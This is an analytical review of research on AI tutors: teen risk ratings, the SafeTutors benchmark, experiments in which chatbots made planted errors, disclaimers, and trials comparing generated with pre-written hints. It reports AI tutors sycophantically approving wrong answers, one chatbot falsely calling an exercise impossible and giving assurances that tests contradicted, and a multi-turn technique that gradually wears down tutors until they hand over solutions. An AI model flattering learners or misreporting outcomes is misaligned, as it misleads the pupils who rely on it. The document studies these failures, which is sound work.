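In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The rating reflects how severe a failure would be as well as how likely it is, so it does not mean that most conversations go wrong. The prompts were extreme by design, and the institute did not measure agreement among its reviewers. The institute states on the same web page that its funders include makers of products it evaluates, though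 it says it keeps full editorial control. An earlier review, Common Sense Media's *Report Finds ChatGPT and Sora Pose Risks to Teens Despite Safety Features*, judged ChatGPT best suited to learning and creative work.

The audit estimates how ChatGPT responds once a teenager is in crisis, while Rori's field record shows how rarely anything alarming came up in a structured conversation with ordinary pupils. A school needs both figures for the same tutor to estimate how many pupils that tutor would let down, and neither source provides both. None of these audits tested a tutor that chooses its replies from a bank.

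### When bad teaching counts as harm

The Youth AI Safety Institute treats an AI tutor doing a pupil's homework as a failure of effectiveness, which it rates separately from safety. Hazra and colleagues, who created the SafeTutors test, count it as a safety failure. They consider the main danger in tutoring to be that pupils stop thinking for themselves, and offensive language a lesser concern.

They started from about 500 problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For the single-turn test, they had a language model add a message in a pupil's voice that invites bad teaching. In one case, after a question about making PVC, the pupil asks for just the steps, without explanation. This produced 3,135 cases. For the multi-turn test, they used a technique from security research that gradually breaks down a chatbot's defences. This produced 2,820 conversations of five to eight messages.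 In one, a pupil working on the price of brown socks starts by asking for an explanation and ends by begging the tutor to solve the problem.

Hazra and colleagues tested the prompts on ten models with freely downloadable weights, all from 2024 or earlier, and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three other models classified each result as harmful or not by majority vote. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the single-turn test, the largest of four related Qwen2.5 models did better than the smallest in 17 combinations of subject and kind of harm, worse in 14, and equally well in 2.

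The most quoted result is a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% in single-turn cases to 77.8% in multi-turn ones. This is only one of the 11 categories. It concerns the learner's relationship with the tutor: trusting it too much, letting it make all the decisions or becoming emotionally attached to it. Averaged over all the categories, harm rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. False or distorted information became much less common:

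| Kind of harm | Models | Single-turn (%) | Multi-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the tutor | Average | 17.7 | 77.8 |
| Relationship with the tutor | GPT-5-mini | 15.1 | 90.5 |
| False or distorted information | Average | 60.5 | 11.9 |
| False or distorted information | GPT-5-mini | 7.6 | 2.7 |

The figures for GPT-5-mini are averages over the three subjects. The 60.5% matches the average for the ten open models alone, so it is weak evidence about newer models. GPT-5-mini rarely gave false information, even when prompts encouraged it, but it did worse than most of the older models on the relationship with the learner in long conversations. A school that checked only whether GPT-5-mini's replies were true would miss nearly all of what was counted as harm in this test.

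Hazra and colleagues conclude that longer conversations make tutors worse, but the rise may be largely due to how the tests count failures. The single-turn test scores each reply, while the multi-turn test scores each conversation as a whole. If 17.7% of replies are harmful, independently of one another, and one harmful reply makes a conversation fail, then 62% of five-reply conversations and 79% of eight-reply conversations will fail. A tutor could therefore reach a failure rate of roughly 77.8% without getting any worse during the conversation.

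By the same arithmetic, false information should have risen to about 99%, but it fell. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the models stay accurate. Differences between the prompts could also explain the drop. A single message can ask outright for a misleading explanation, whereas the long conversations begin with a legitimate problem and often build up to a demand for the answer. To find out whether length itself matters, researchers would have to put the same request at the start of some conversations and at the end of others.

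The choice of prompts also makes all these rates unsuitable as estimates of what happens in class. GPT-5.2 screened the cases and kept only those it classified as pedagogically unsafe. Doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample and agreed that 87.1% of its cases fitted the intended kind of harm. The situations are realistic, since many pupils ask for answers, but a real lesson would not consist entirely of them.

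GPT-5.2 was also one of the three judges, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model. Kasneci and Kasneci found that GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own replies in their test of sycophancy, so it might also be lenient towards GPT-5-mini, a model from the same company. A majority vote limits the effect of one lenient judge. Two doctoral students labelled 900 single replies and 300 conversations by hand, with an agreement of 0.76, but their sample came from three of the open models and did not include GPT-5-mini.

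Whether such failures belong under "safety" is partly a dispute about words, but it has practical effects. Developers who treat safety only as a matter of offensive language may approve a tutor that teaches nothing. Hazra and colleagues support a broader meaning by citing research on older tutoring systems, in which students who exploited the hints to avoid thinking tended to learn less. A fluent tutor that solves every problem makes it even easier to avoid thinking.

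However, this broad meaning of harm puts a complete solution to an equation under the same heading as a missed warning of suicide, although the first calls for a better hint and the second for an adult to step in. It also turns disagreements about teaching into findings of harm. When a pupil has asked for help four times and still cannot set up the equation, many good teachers would work through the problem and then set a similar one. A judge following SafeTutors might well mark that as harmful. Separate figures for dangerous content, missed crises and poor teaching would be more useful to schools, which can't tell from a single harm rate which problem they have.

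Hazra and colleagues didn't test a reply bank. A bank containing only hints and questions could do very well on parts of their test, because it couldn't give a full solution however much a pupil begged, but it would fail a pupil who really needed to see the problem solved.

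## Experiments on what a tutor's errors do to learners

A wrong reply does much less harm if the learner recognises it as wrong, so a tutor's error rate is only a partial measure of the danger. Researchers have therefore given learners tutors with known errors and observed how they perform. Two such experiments from 2025 seem to disagree. In one, a chatbot's errors roughly halved learners' scores on statistics problems. In the other, learners whose mathematics feedback always contained errors improved more than learners who had no feedback.

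### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and placed it in an online course like those on Coursera. They programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked while working through practice problems. They also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

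Participants had more ways to check their tutor than most pupils do, and they were paid for checking. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Errors that participants didn't detect also lowered their belief in their own ability (self-efficacy).

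Some participants probably noticed errors without reporting them. In an earlier experiment with a similar button, Li, Hsu and colleagues (*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, 2023) found that 17 of 36 participants had not reported every mistake they thought they saw. But scores in the statistics course would hardly have fallen so far if most people had noticed the errors and ignored them.

The fall was large partly because the errors concerned the topics that participants were practising. Errors about side issues would presumably have caused a smaller one. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between participants instead of relying purely on random assignment. But imperfect adjustment is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points or more.

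Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with the reply, or may hold a misconception that the error confirms. Others accepted replies because the chatbot sounded confident and they were new to the subject. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

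The errors affected some people more than others. People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Scores fell further among women and among people who knew less about statistics. These subgroup results are more tentative than the main one because splitting 177 people leaves few in each group. Li suggests introducing such chatbots when students are preparing for a test, not when they are first learning a concept. That would make errors easier to catch, but it would also withhold the tutor when many students most want one.

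### Feedback that always contained errors

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All of them worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. In another, half of the feedback contained errors, and in a third, all of it did. The last group received no feedback. The researchers asked each learner the same two questions before and after each lesson and took the rise in score as the learning gain.

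The accurate group and the always-wrong group both improved significantly more than the group without feedback. The half-wrong group showed no statistically significant improvement. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the task and felt more confused than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the inaccuracies and so thought harder about the feedback.

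Another possible explanation is that feedback counted as wrong if it contained any error, so the rest of it may have been correct and useful. A worked solution with a slip in the third line still shows the learner which method to use, while a learner who gets no feedback isn't shown a method.

Learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognizing the difference. It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because the published abstract contradicts itself. According to the abstract, the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, but perceived usefulness also declined as errors increased.

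### How both results can be true

Li, Song and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while Steinbach and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing wrong feedback with no feedback. Wrong feedback could easily be worse than accurate feedback and still better than none. The mathematics experiment had about 63 learners in each group, so it could also have missed a moderate difference between the accurate and always-wrong groups.

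The errors also differed in how easily learners could discover them. A tutor that is wrong on every problem gives learners many chances to catch it. Suppose that a learner has a 15% chance of noticing each error, as in the statistics course, and that these chances are independent. The chance of noticing at least one of n errors is then

1 − 0.85ⁿ,

which is 15% for one error, 62% for six and 86% for twelve. A learner who has caught one error will probably read the remaining feedback more suspiciously and catch others. A tutor that makes one mistake in a lesson gives no such warning, and current tutors are much more like that than like one that is always wrong. The always-wrong group is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a real lesson.

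The half-wrong group comes closer, and its result is less reassuring. Perhaps mixed feedback is harder to use because a learner can't simply trust or ignore all of it. But the result could also be due to chance, because a significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the groups differ.

The tests differed too. Steinbach and colleagues asked the same questions before and after the lesson, which usually raises the second score because learners can keep thinking about a question they have already seen. This would have helped all four groups, so on its own it can't explain why two did better than the group without feedback. But it makes the gains less impressive, because a learner who can now answer two familiar questions may still fail a new one.

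In the statistics course, the low scores came from practice problems that participants solved while using the faulty chatbot. Some may have copied a wrong answer without remembering it for long. Practice scores can also understate the harm. MPT Solutions' *The AI Tutor Everyone Builds Is the One Students Ignore* notes that in a trial of GPT-4 in Turkish schools, unrestricted access left pupils doing worse once the tool was gone. To find out how long learners remember a tutor's false statements, researchers would have to test them weeks later, on new questions and without the tutor.

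### Approval of a wrong answer

A tutor's approval of a wrong answer seems to be among the hardest errors for learners to notice. The evidence comes from a programming course at the University of Illinois, in which students read a few lines of Python and explain in plain English what the code does. An automatic grader, which is a simple statistical program and not a language model, marks each explanation right or wrong. It is about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. Students also see model answers whatever the verdict, and in the experiment they saw a diagram of the code too.

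Li, Hsu and colleagues invited students to a set of practice problems and secretly fixed the verdicts on four of them. Two problems always came back as right and two always as wrong. The students then answered slightly altered versions, in which, for example, "<" had become ">". The analysis covers 36 students who worked alone in an online survey and 29 who worked during an interview. The researchers estimated how likely a student was to get the altered problem right after each kind of verdict:

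| Practice answer and verdict | Later answer right, survey (%) | Later answer right, interview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 16.3 | 28.8 |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Right answer, marked wrong | 36.3 | 61.7 |

In the survey, marking a wrong answer right cut the chance of a correct answer later by more than half, even though correct model answers were on the same screen. Students spent less time on the feedback when the grader marked their answer right, and one interviewee said they did not usually read the model answers in that case. Those who did read them often judged their own answer "similar" and moved on. Survey participants recognised that a wrong answer was wrong about 75% of the time when the grader marked it wrong, and about 20% when the grader marked it right.

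Rejecting a correct answer did a different kind of harm. In 23 cases, a student whose correct answer had been rejected went on to get the altered problem wrong. In all but one of these cases, the student still understood the code, but had often reworded a good explanation until it was too vague. One student decided that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, dropped it, and lost the mark for leaving out that kind of detail. The loss in the survey was large, but based on only 19 cases. In the interviews, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because students had to explain their reasoning aloud and so thought more carefully about the feedback.

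Students were also more suspicious of the less deceptive error, rejecting correct answers. Survey participants guessed on average that the grader rejected 29% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones.

Knowing more protected students in the other two experiments, but not in this one. In the survey, students who expected an A noticed undeserved approval less often than the rest (18% against 28%). Their chance of getting the altered problem right fell from 45% to 19%, while the weaker students' fell from 24% to 11%, a similar drop in proportion. Knowledge presumably helps a student judge what a tutor says about the subject, but a strong student who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to question a tutor that agrees.

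A tutor that sends the stored reply "That is correct" after a wrong answer makes the same mistake as this grader, so the pupil is unlikely to notice. Generated replies have the same weakness whenever the model misjudges an answer. Some of the models that Yasir and colleagues tested misjudged most of the wrong steps in logic proofs.

Ranking tutors by their number of errors alone can therefore put them in the wrong order, because pupils notice some errors more easily than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that one tutor is wrong in 5 of every 100 replies and pupils notice 80% of its errors, which leaves 1 unnoticed. If another tutor is wrong in only 2 of every 100 replies but pupils notice just 15% of its errors, an average of 1.7 go unnoticed.

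### What learners notice, and what they do about it

People also judge a tutor's reliability by the errors they can see. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), participants solved mathematics problems with two artificial fellow students. "Alice" understood the concepts but made arithmetic errors, while "Charlie" calculated accurately but misunderstood the concepts. Participants rated Alice more harshly on nearly every quality. Learners can catch an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but they must understand a concept to catch a conceptual error, so a tutor with Charlie's faults could keep its good reputation for a long time.

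Students can be very good at spotting errors when asked to look for them. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems, two of them wrong. The students had to accept or reject each solution without using AI. They rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 cases (92%), far above the 15% in the statistics course.

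The tasks behind these sharply contrasting results had little in common. The engineering students weren't beginners, since they had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electricity, and their only task was to judge the solution. The statistics learners were trying to solve something else and had to decide for themselves when to stop and check. The engineering result also rests on only two wrong solutions. Still, it suggests that the habit of checking is at least as rare as the ability to check. Students who used AI more often were somewhat worse at judging solutions (a correlation of −0.36).

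Students who notice a tutor's mistake may not trust the rest of what it tells them any less. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with a tutor they believed was either a human or an AI. They reported five mistakes in each condition and usually explained them away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them. One student wrote that some code removed the items that weren't strings, when it actually removed the strings. The AI tutor accepted this answer, and the student realised it was wrong only on seeing the model answers. The student explained the tutor's mistake by saying that AI "doesn't remember a lot, I guess".

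A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from repeated failure. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used a task that GPT-3.5 was likely to get wrong. After several failed attempts, the chatbot told one participant that the exercise was impossible, and the participant closed the session. It gave others assurances that the automatic tests contradicted. Those tests were the participants' best protection, because they showed that the code was wrong even to someone who didn't understand why. But the participant who gave up seems to have blamed the exercise, not the chatbot, and a count of wrong beliefs would miss abandoned exercises.

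### Mistakes that learners are told to find

Teachers sometimes deliberately show pupils erroneous examples, which are worked solutions with one or more errors for the pupil to find and correct. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) tested this with 208 middle-school pupils learning decimals. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, while the other solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The pupils who corrected errors did better on a delayed test and were better at judging whether an answer was right, although they liked the lessons less.

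The benefit took time to appear. *Erroneous examples versus problem solving* (2012), which also concerns middle-school pupils and decimals, reports no difference on a test straight after the lessons but an advantage for erroneous examples on a later one. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the experiment with 390 pupils and again found a delayed benefit. The method doesn't always work. Vorobeva, Douglas and Muldner, in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, added erroneous examples to a fraction tutor for undergraduates, and the students who received them learned no more than those who didn't.

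These results make it easier to believe that Steinbach and colleagues' always-wrong feedback could have helped, but they offer little reassurance about accidental errors. The pupils working on decimals knew that the solution was wrong and that they had to find the error, and the errors were chosen to match common misconceptions. A pupil whose tutor makes an unexpected mistake has none of this help and may not realise there is anything to correct.

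A teacher could still use the method to prepare students for an unreliable tutor. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends that programming students practise on a mixture of AI output, some of it correct, some obviously or subtly wrong, some plausible but unsuitable in context, and some correct for the wrong reason. They also need something independent to check it against, such as tests or documentation. Stored examples would suit this well because the teacher has to know which ones are wrong.

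### Warning learners about errors

The usual remedy, much cheaper than training, is to display a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and leave the checking to the user. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a stronger version in a database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. They gave a GPT-4 tutor to the 199 students who completed a bonus assignment. For some students, the tutor was instructed to end every reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. Students first answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

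The tutor was bad at this question. The researchers had not intended this, but it made the experiment much more informative. After the students consulted the tutor, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale.

The students who saw the reminders lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others. If the reminders had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Bo and colleagues conclude that the reminders improved performance, which is a little stronger than their figures justify, because the reminders may have prevented most of the loss or hardly any of it. The reminders did seem to make students write more, at 26 words per message instead of 22, perhaps because students were explaining their reasoning to the tutor.

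Bo and colleagues partly blame sycophancy for the tutor's poor advice. Students tended to ask things like "is option c correct?", and one of the options was "None of these", so a tutor inclined to agree could easily confirm a wrong choice. Students wouldn't know from a general reminder to check for accuracy that this way of asking is risky.

Many of the students did not want to check the tutor's answers themselves. They asked for citations, accuracy figures or a guarantee, and one wanted the tutor to be responsible for any mistakes that affected an exam. Others were willing to trust the tutor because their instructor had approved it. That trust has some basis if the tutor retrieves its replies from a bank the instructor has read, but an instructor can read only a sample of what a generative tutor might write.

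A tutor can also sound unsure in the reply itself. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. Expressing the same doubt in every reply could be expected to have mixed effects, because learners who take it seriously will discard good advice along with bad. Shorter replies were more clearly helpful, at least for errors in logic, which learners detected more often, but learners did not consult other resources more often.

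When errors are rare, learners who are suspicious of every reply can reject more correct replies than wrong ones. The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's experiment rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but they also rejected 21% of the correct ones. If they rejected a tutor's replies at the same rates, and the tutor was wrong in 50 replies out of 1,000, they would reject 46 wrong replies and about 200 correct ones, so four out of five rejected replies would be correct. Checking a textbook would settle some of these cases, but most learners in the statistics course struggled to detect errors even with a textbook and the internet available.

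A warning can also change how pupils use a tutor that makes no mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback. The tutor used no language model; the researchers had written all of Maddox's messages in advance and included no deliberate errors. In each of seven classes, they randomly chose twelve pupils to see a message that "Maddox can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw only a request to read his messages carefully.

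The warned pupils requested 1.09 hints per step of a problem, compared with 0.75 for the others. Their error rates were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.46 per step, and the time they took did not differ by more than chance could explain. The warning led to about 45% more requests for help without any visible improvement in the work. The researchers had also planned to compare learning, but class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test.

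Distrust is one explanation for the extra hint requests, since a pupil who doubts a hint may ask for another to compare it with. But a pupil who thoroughly distrusted Maddox would presumably have asked for fewer. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may instead have made pupils less sure of themselves. They also acknowledge that asking for more hints can be a way to avoid thinking.

Whatever the reason, the pupils couldn't know that this tutor's hints were safe. Pupils don't need to recheck hints that a teacher has already checked, but a school loses some of this advantage if it puts the same warning on every tutor. A warning shown only beside generated replies would at least make pupils cautious about the replies that no teacher had checked.

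## Classroom and online trials of generated help against pre-written help

Help that a person writes in advance is easier to keep free of errors, but a language model can respond to what a pupil wrote. Several trials have measured what pupils gain from such responses.

Some of these trials compare generated help with pre-written hints. Each hint belongs to a known exercise and appears unchanged whenever a pupil needs help with it. The program doesn't search a bank for the hint, so it can't send one meant for a different problem. Other trials compare generated help with a textbook or an ordinary lesson, which makes their results harder to apply to stored help.

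### Hints that a model wrote in advance

A language model can also write hints before the lesson. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics*, tried this with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it 75 algebra and statistics textbook problems, one at a time, and kept each response as a possible hint. ChatGPT usually wrote a full worked solution without special instructions. Six undergraduates who produced content for a tutoring system then checked the hints and rejected an average of 24 of the 75 (32%). Every rejected hint had both wrong working and a wrong answer. None of the hints contained inappropriate language.

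A majority vote removed most of the errors. Pardos and Bhandari had ChatGPT answer each problem ten times and took the most common final answer. The error rate fell to 0% in elementary algebra and 2% in intermediate and college algebra, but only to 13% in statistics.

The vote works well when a model's mistakes are scattered. Four correct responses out of ten are enough if the other six all give different wrong answers, but not if those six make the same mistake, which is presumably what happened with some of the statistics problems. The method also needs comparable final answers, so it suits worked solutions much better than conversation, where it would be hard to vote on whether a tutor should now ask "Why did you subtract 5?"

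Pardos and Bhandari recruited online workers to test whether people learned from the hints, and 274 completed the study. Each took a three-question test, worked through five practice problems, and took the same test again. During practice, one randomly chosen group could open ChatGPT's worked solutions, another could open hints written by undergraduates with tutoring experience, and the rest could see only the final answers.

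| Help during practice | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's hints | 43.5 | 60.5 | 17.0 |
| Human tutors' hints | 53.5 | 65.1 | 11.6 |
| Final answers only | 55.2 | 57.0 | 1.9 |

Only ChatGPT's hints did significantly better than final answers alone. But the difference between ChatGPT's hints and the human-written ones could easily be chance, and the people who got ChatGPT's hints had more room to improve because they started about ten points lower. In an earlier pilot with 77 people, the human-written hints did better.

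Participants never saw the incorrect hints, because Bhandari screened all the hints before the experiment and any problem with a failed hint became ineligible. The trial therefore compared two sets of stored, checked hints, so its result is not evidence against pre-written help. If anything, it suggests that such help can be quicker to prepare. Checking a hint took 38 seconds on average, and Pardos and Bhandari estimate that ChatGPT's hints took a twentieth of the time people needed to write theirs. Current models solve similar problems far more reliably, so a school repeating the exercise today would discard far fewer hints.

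### Explaining a mistake or talking it through

A hint written in advance can address only mistakes that its writer expected. *Turning Errors into Successes*, an experiment published in November 2026 by Asher, Cao and Carvalho, tested whether learners benefit when a model responds to their own mistake. The participants were 400 American adults, recruited online, who had failed to turn a word problem about a fence into an equation.

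They practised on three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

After each problem, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a diagram and a general explanation, which were the same for everyone. A third group got all of this and, if they had made a mistake, two or three sentences about it that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot. The fourth group chatted with Gemini 3.5 Flash instead. The model had the correct equation and the general explanation, but it held back the answer and asked guiding questions. If the learner still had no correct equation after six replies from the model, it gave and explained the answer.

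(A model had written the general explanation too, but before the experiment, so for the participants it worked like any other pre-written text.)

In one chat, the tutor responded to each of a participant's errors, which the fixed explanation could not do. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500, and the tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate. The participant got that right, but then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant then found the correct equation.

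All the participants then took a test that included harder versions of the practice problems:

| Feedback during practice | Score on harder versions (%) | Practice time (minutes) | Frustration (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41 | 6.8 | 3.13 |
| General explanation | 48 | 6.8 | 3.23 |
| General explanation plus the learner's own mistake | 42 | 7.3 | 3.05 |
| Guided conversation | 54 | 13.3 | 2.53 |

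Adding explanations of people's own mistakes to a stored, general explanation had no detectable benefit. The group that got both scored slightly lower than the group that got only the general explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The added sentences may have been redundant, since the general explanation already covered the problem. This result is useful for a school that worries about errors, because the stored explanation did at least as well on its own.

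The guided conversation looks better. The tutor led people to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors. On the harder versions, they scored 9 points above the average of the two groups that read explanations, which was just statistically significant. The researchers had predicted no benefit, which makes the result a little more convincing. But they scored only 6 points above the group that read the general explanation, and with about 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The conversation also showed no benefit on a problem with a missing side, like the one everybody had failed at the start, or on a problem that combined several complications.

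The conversation also took almost twice as long. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems, but the experiment didn't test this. The effect on motivation is harder to dismiss. People who had the conversation found the session more interesting, less frustrating and less draining than those who read explanations, even though it took longer.

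Some of this benefit may not depend on a language model. The conversation made learners try again after a mistake and broke the problem into smaller questions. An author could do both in advance by writing sub-questions for common mistakes and letting learners retry until they succeed. An experienced teacher might well foresee, for example, that some learners would remove a whole side to make room for a gate. The researchers suggest testing such a version against the generated one. Until someone does, their experiment supports conversation over explanation more strongly than it supports generated help over stored help.

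### A stored hint for every wrong answer

The mathematics platform Eedi makes nearly every mistake predictable by limiting the answers pupils can give. Its exercises are multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, each matching a common misconception. A pupil who picks a wrong option gets a pre-written hint about that misconception, so the program doesn't have to interpret written answers.

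*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, compared these hints with tutoring by text chat. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools in the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to the hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform started a chat and randomly chose either a human tutor or a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the messages. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the pupil saw it.

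LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and Eedi's explanation of the misconception behind that answer, so it did not have to identify the misconception itself. The generated messages therefore drew on much the same expert preparation as the hints.

After getting help, pupils tried the same question again. Those who failed had up to two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The table shows how often they succeeded, adjusted for their performance before the trial:

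| Help | Same question again (%) | Any later question on the topic (%) | First question on the next topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4 | 86.8 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 94.9 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM with a human tutor's approval | 93.0 | 95.4 | 66.2 |

The gap of more than 25 points on the same question is weak evidence of learning, because pupils in the chats had just discussed that question with a tutor, often until they found the answer.

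The middle column doesn't measure success on the new question alone either, because it also counts every pupil who got the retry right. In the unadjusted figures, which are a better guide, 35.5% of pupils failed the retry after a hint, and about 62% of these then got the new question right. Guessing would give 50%, since they had two attempts at a question with four options. Too few pupils failed the retry after a chat (about 39 with a human tutor and 29 with LearnLM) to compare their results on the new question.

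The next topic is the best test of the three, because nobody had helped the pupils with that question. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM under supervision did 10 points better than those who had read a hint (95% interval 5 to 15). Pupils helped by human tutors did about 5 points better than those who had read a hint, but this difference is less certain. The LearnLM pupils also did about 5 points better than those helped by human tutors (interval −1 to 12). For comparison, pupils who had needed no help on the previous topic got 69.0% right.

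The hints may have looked worse than they were. If a pupil cancelled a chat before the tutor's first message, the platform showed a hint instead, and the researchers counted the case under hints. Pupils who cancel may be impatient or uninterested, so they might do worse on the next question whatever help they get. The intervals may also be too narrow, because thousands of results came from only 165 pupils. All the questions on the next topic came on the same day, so the trial didn't measure what pupils remembered a week later.

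Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that pre-written help puts learners at a disadvantage. The hints were specific and the program had little chance of choosing the wrong one, yet pupils did better after a conversation.

### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The tutors who supervised LearnLM approved 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts without changes. In another 2%, they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to alter or delete an emoji. After the trial, they reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced. They found five factual errors (0.1% of all drafts) and no harmful content.

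Most of the five errors were about the conversation or the exercise rather than mathematics in general. In one, LearnLM wrote that the pupil had chosen "Certain" for a probability question, and the tutor changed this to "Impossible". Another draft asked for three numbers when there were two, and a third contained the Chinese word for "triangle". The errors were small, and the tutors corrected all five before the pupils saw them.

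The 0.1% figure is a minimum, though, because the review covered only drafts that a tutor had changed and missed any false statement a tutor approved without noticing. The definition of an error was also narrow. The tutors changed about 310 drafts to improve "factual or contextual clarity", but only five drafts counted as wrong. Herklotz and colleagues, who found errors in 7.0% of GPT-4's exam feedback, counted anything that might confuse a student. LearnLM was probably more accurate, but much of the difference between 7.0% and 0.1% could come from how errors were counted.

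The tutors most often changed a draft because of its pace (44.3% of edits). Unlike a pre-written hint, LearnLM tended to keep asking pupils to explain their thinking after they had found the answer, when some of them wanted to leave.

The trial is weak evidence about how LearnLM would perform without supervision. Pupils received its messages only after a qualified teacher had accepted or corrected them, so the learning results reflect the work of both the model and the teacher. The error rate of the drafts might also differ without supervision. When a teacher replaced a bad draft, LearnLM wrote its next one from the corrected conversation. In an unsupervised chat, the bad message would stay in the conversation, and the model might build on it.

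The trial also cannot rule out rare but serious failures. The tutors found no harmful drafts among 3,617, but even if they would have caught every one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200. In a school where pupils receive 10,000 messages a week, that could mean about eight harmful messages a week.

### A chatbot that was right half the time

The tutoring chats on Eedi began automatically after a mistake, and a teacher supervised them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues let pupils decide what to ask a chatbot. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a short exam without help. During practice, some classes had a plain GPT-4 chatbot,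 some had a version with guardrails, and the rest had their textbooks and notes.

The plain chatbot's prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the pupil solve it. To test its accuracy, the researchers sent the chatbot the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the chatbot was right 51% of the time. It reasoned wrongly in 42% of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8%.

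For the guarded version, teachers wrote one or more correct solutions to each problem, a list of likely mistakes, and advice on responding to them. In one problem, pupils have to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions include the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. Under these instructions, the tutor must begin by asking what the pupil knows about the slopes of parallel lines, must warn a pupil who thinks the slope is 2, and must not reveal the full solution.

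| Help during practice | Practice score (%) | Exam score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The scores for the two chatbots add their estimated effects to the average for textbooks and notes.)

Both chatbots raised practice scores a great deal, but neither raised exam scores. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did about a sixth worse on the exam than those with textbooks, but did not think they had learned any less.

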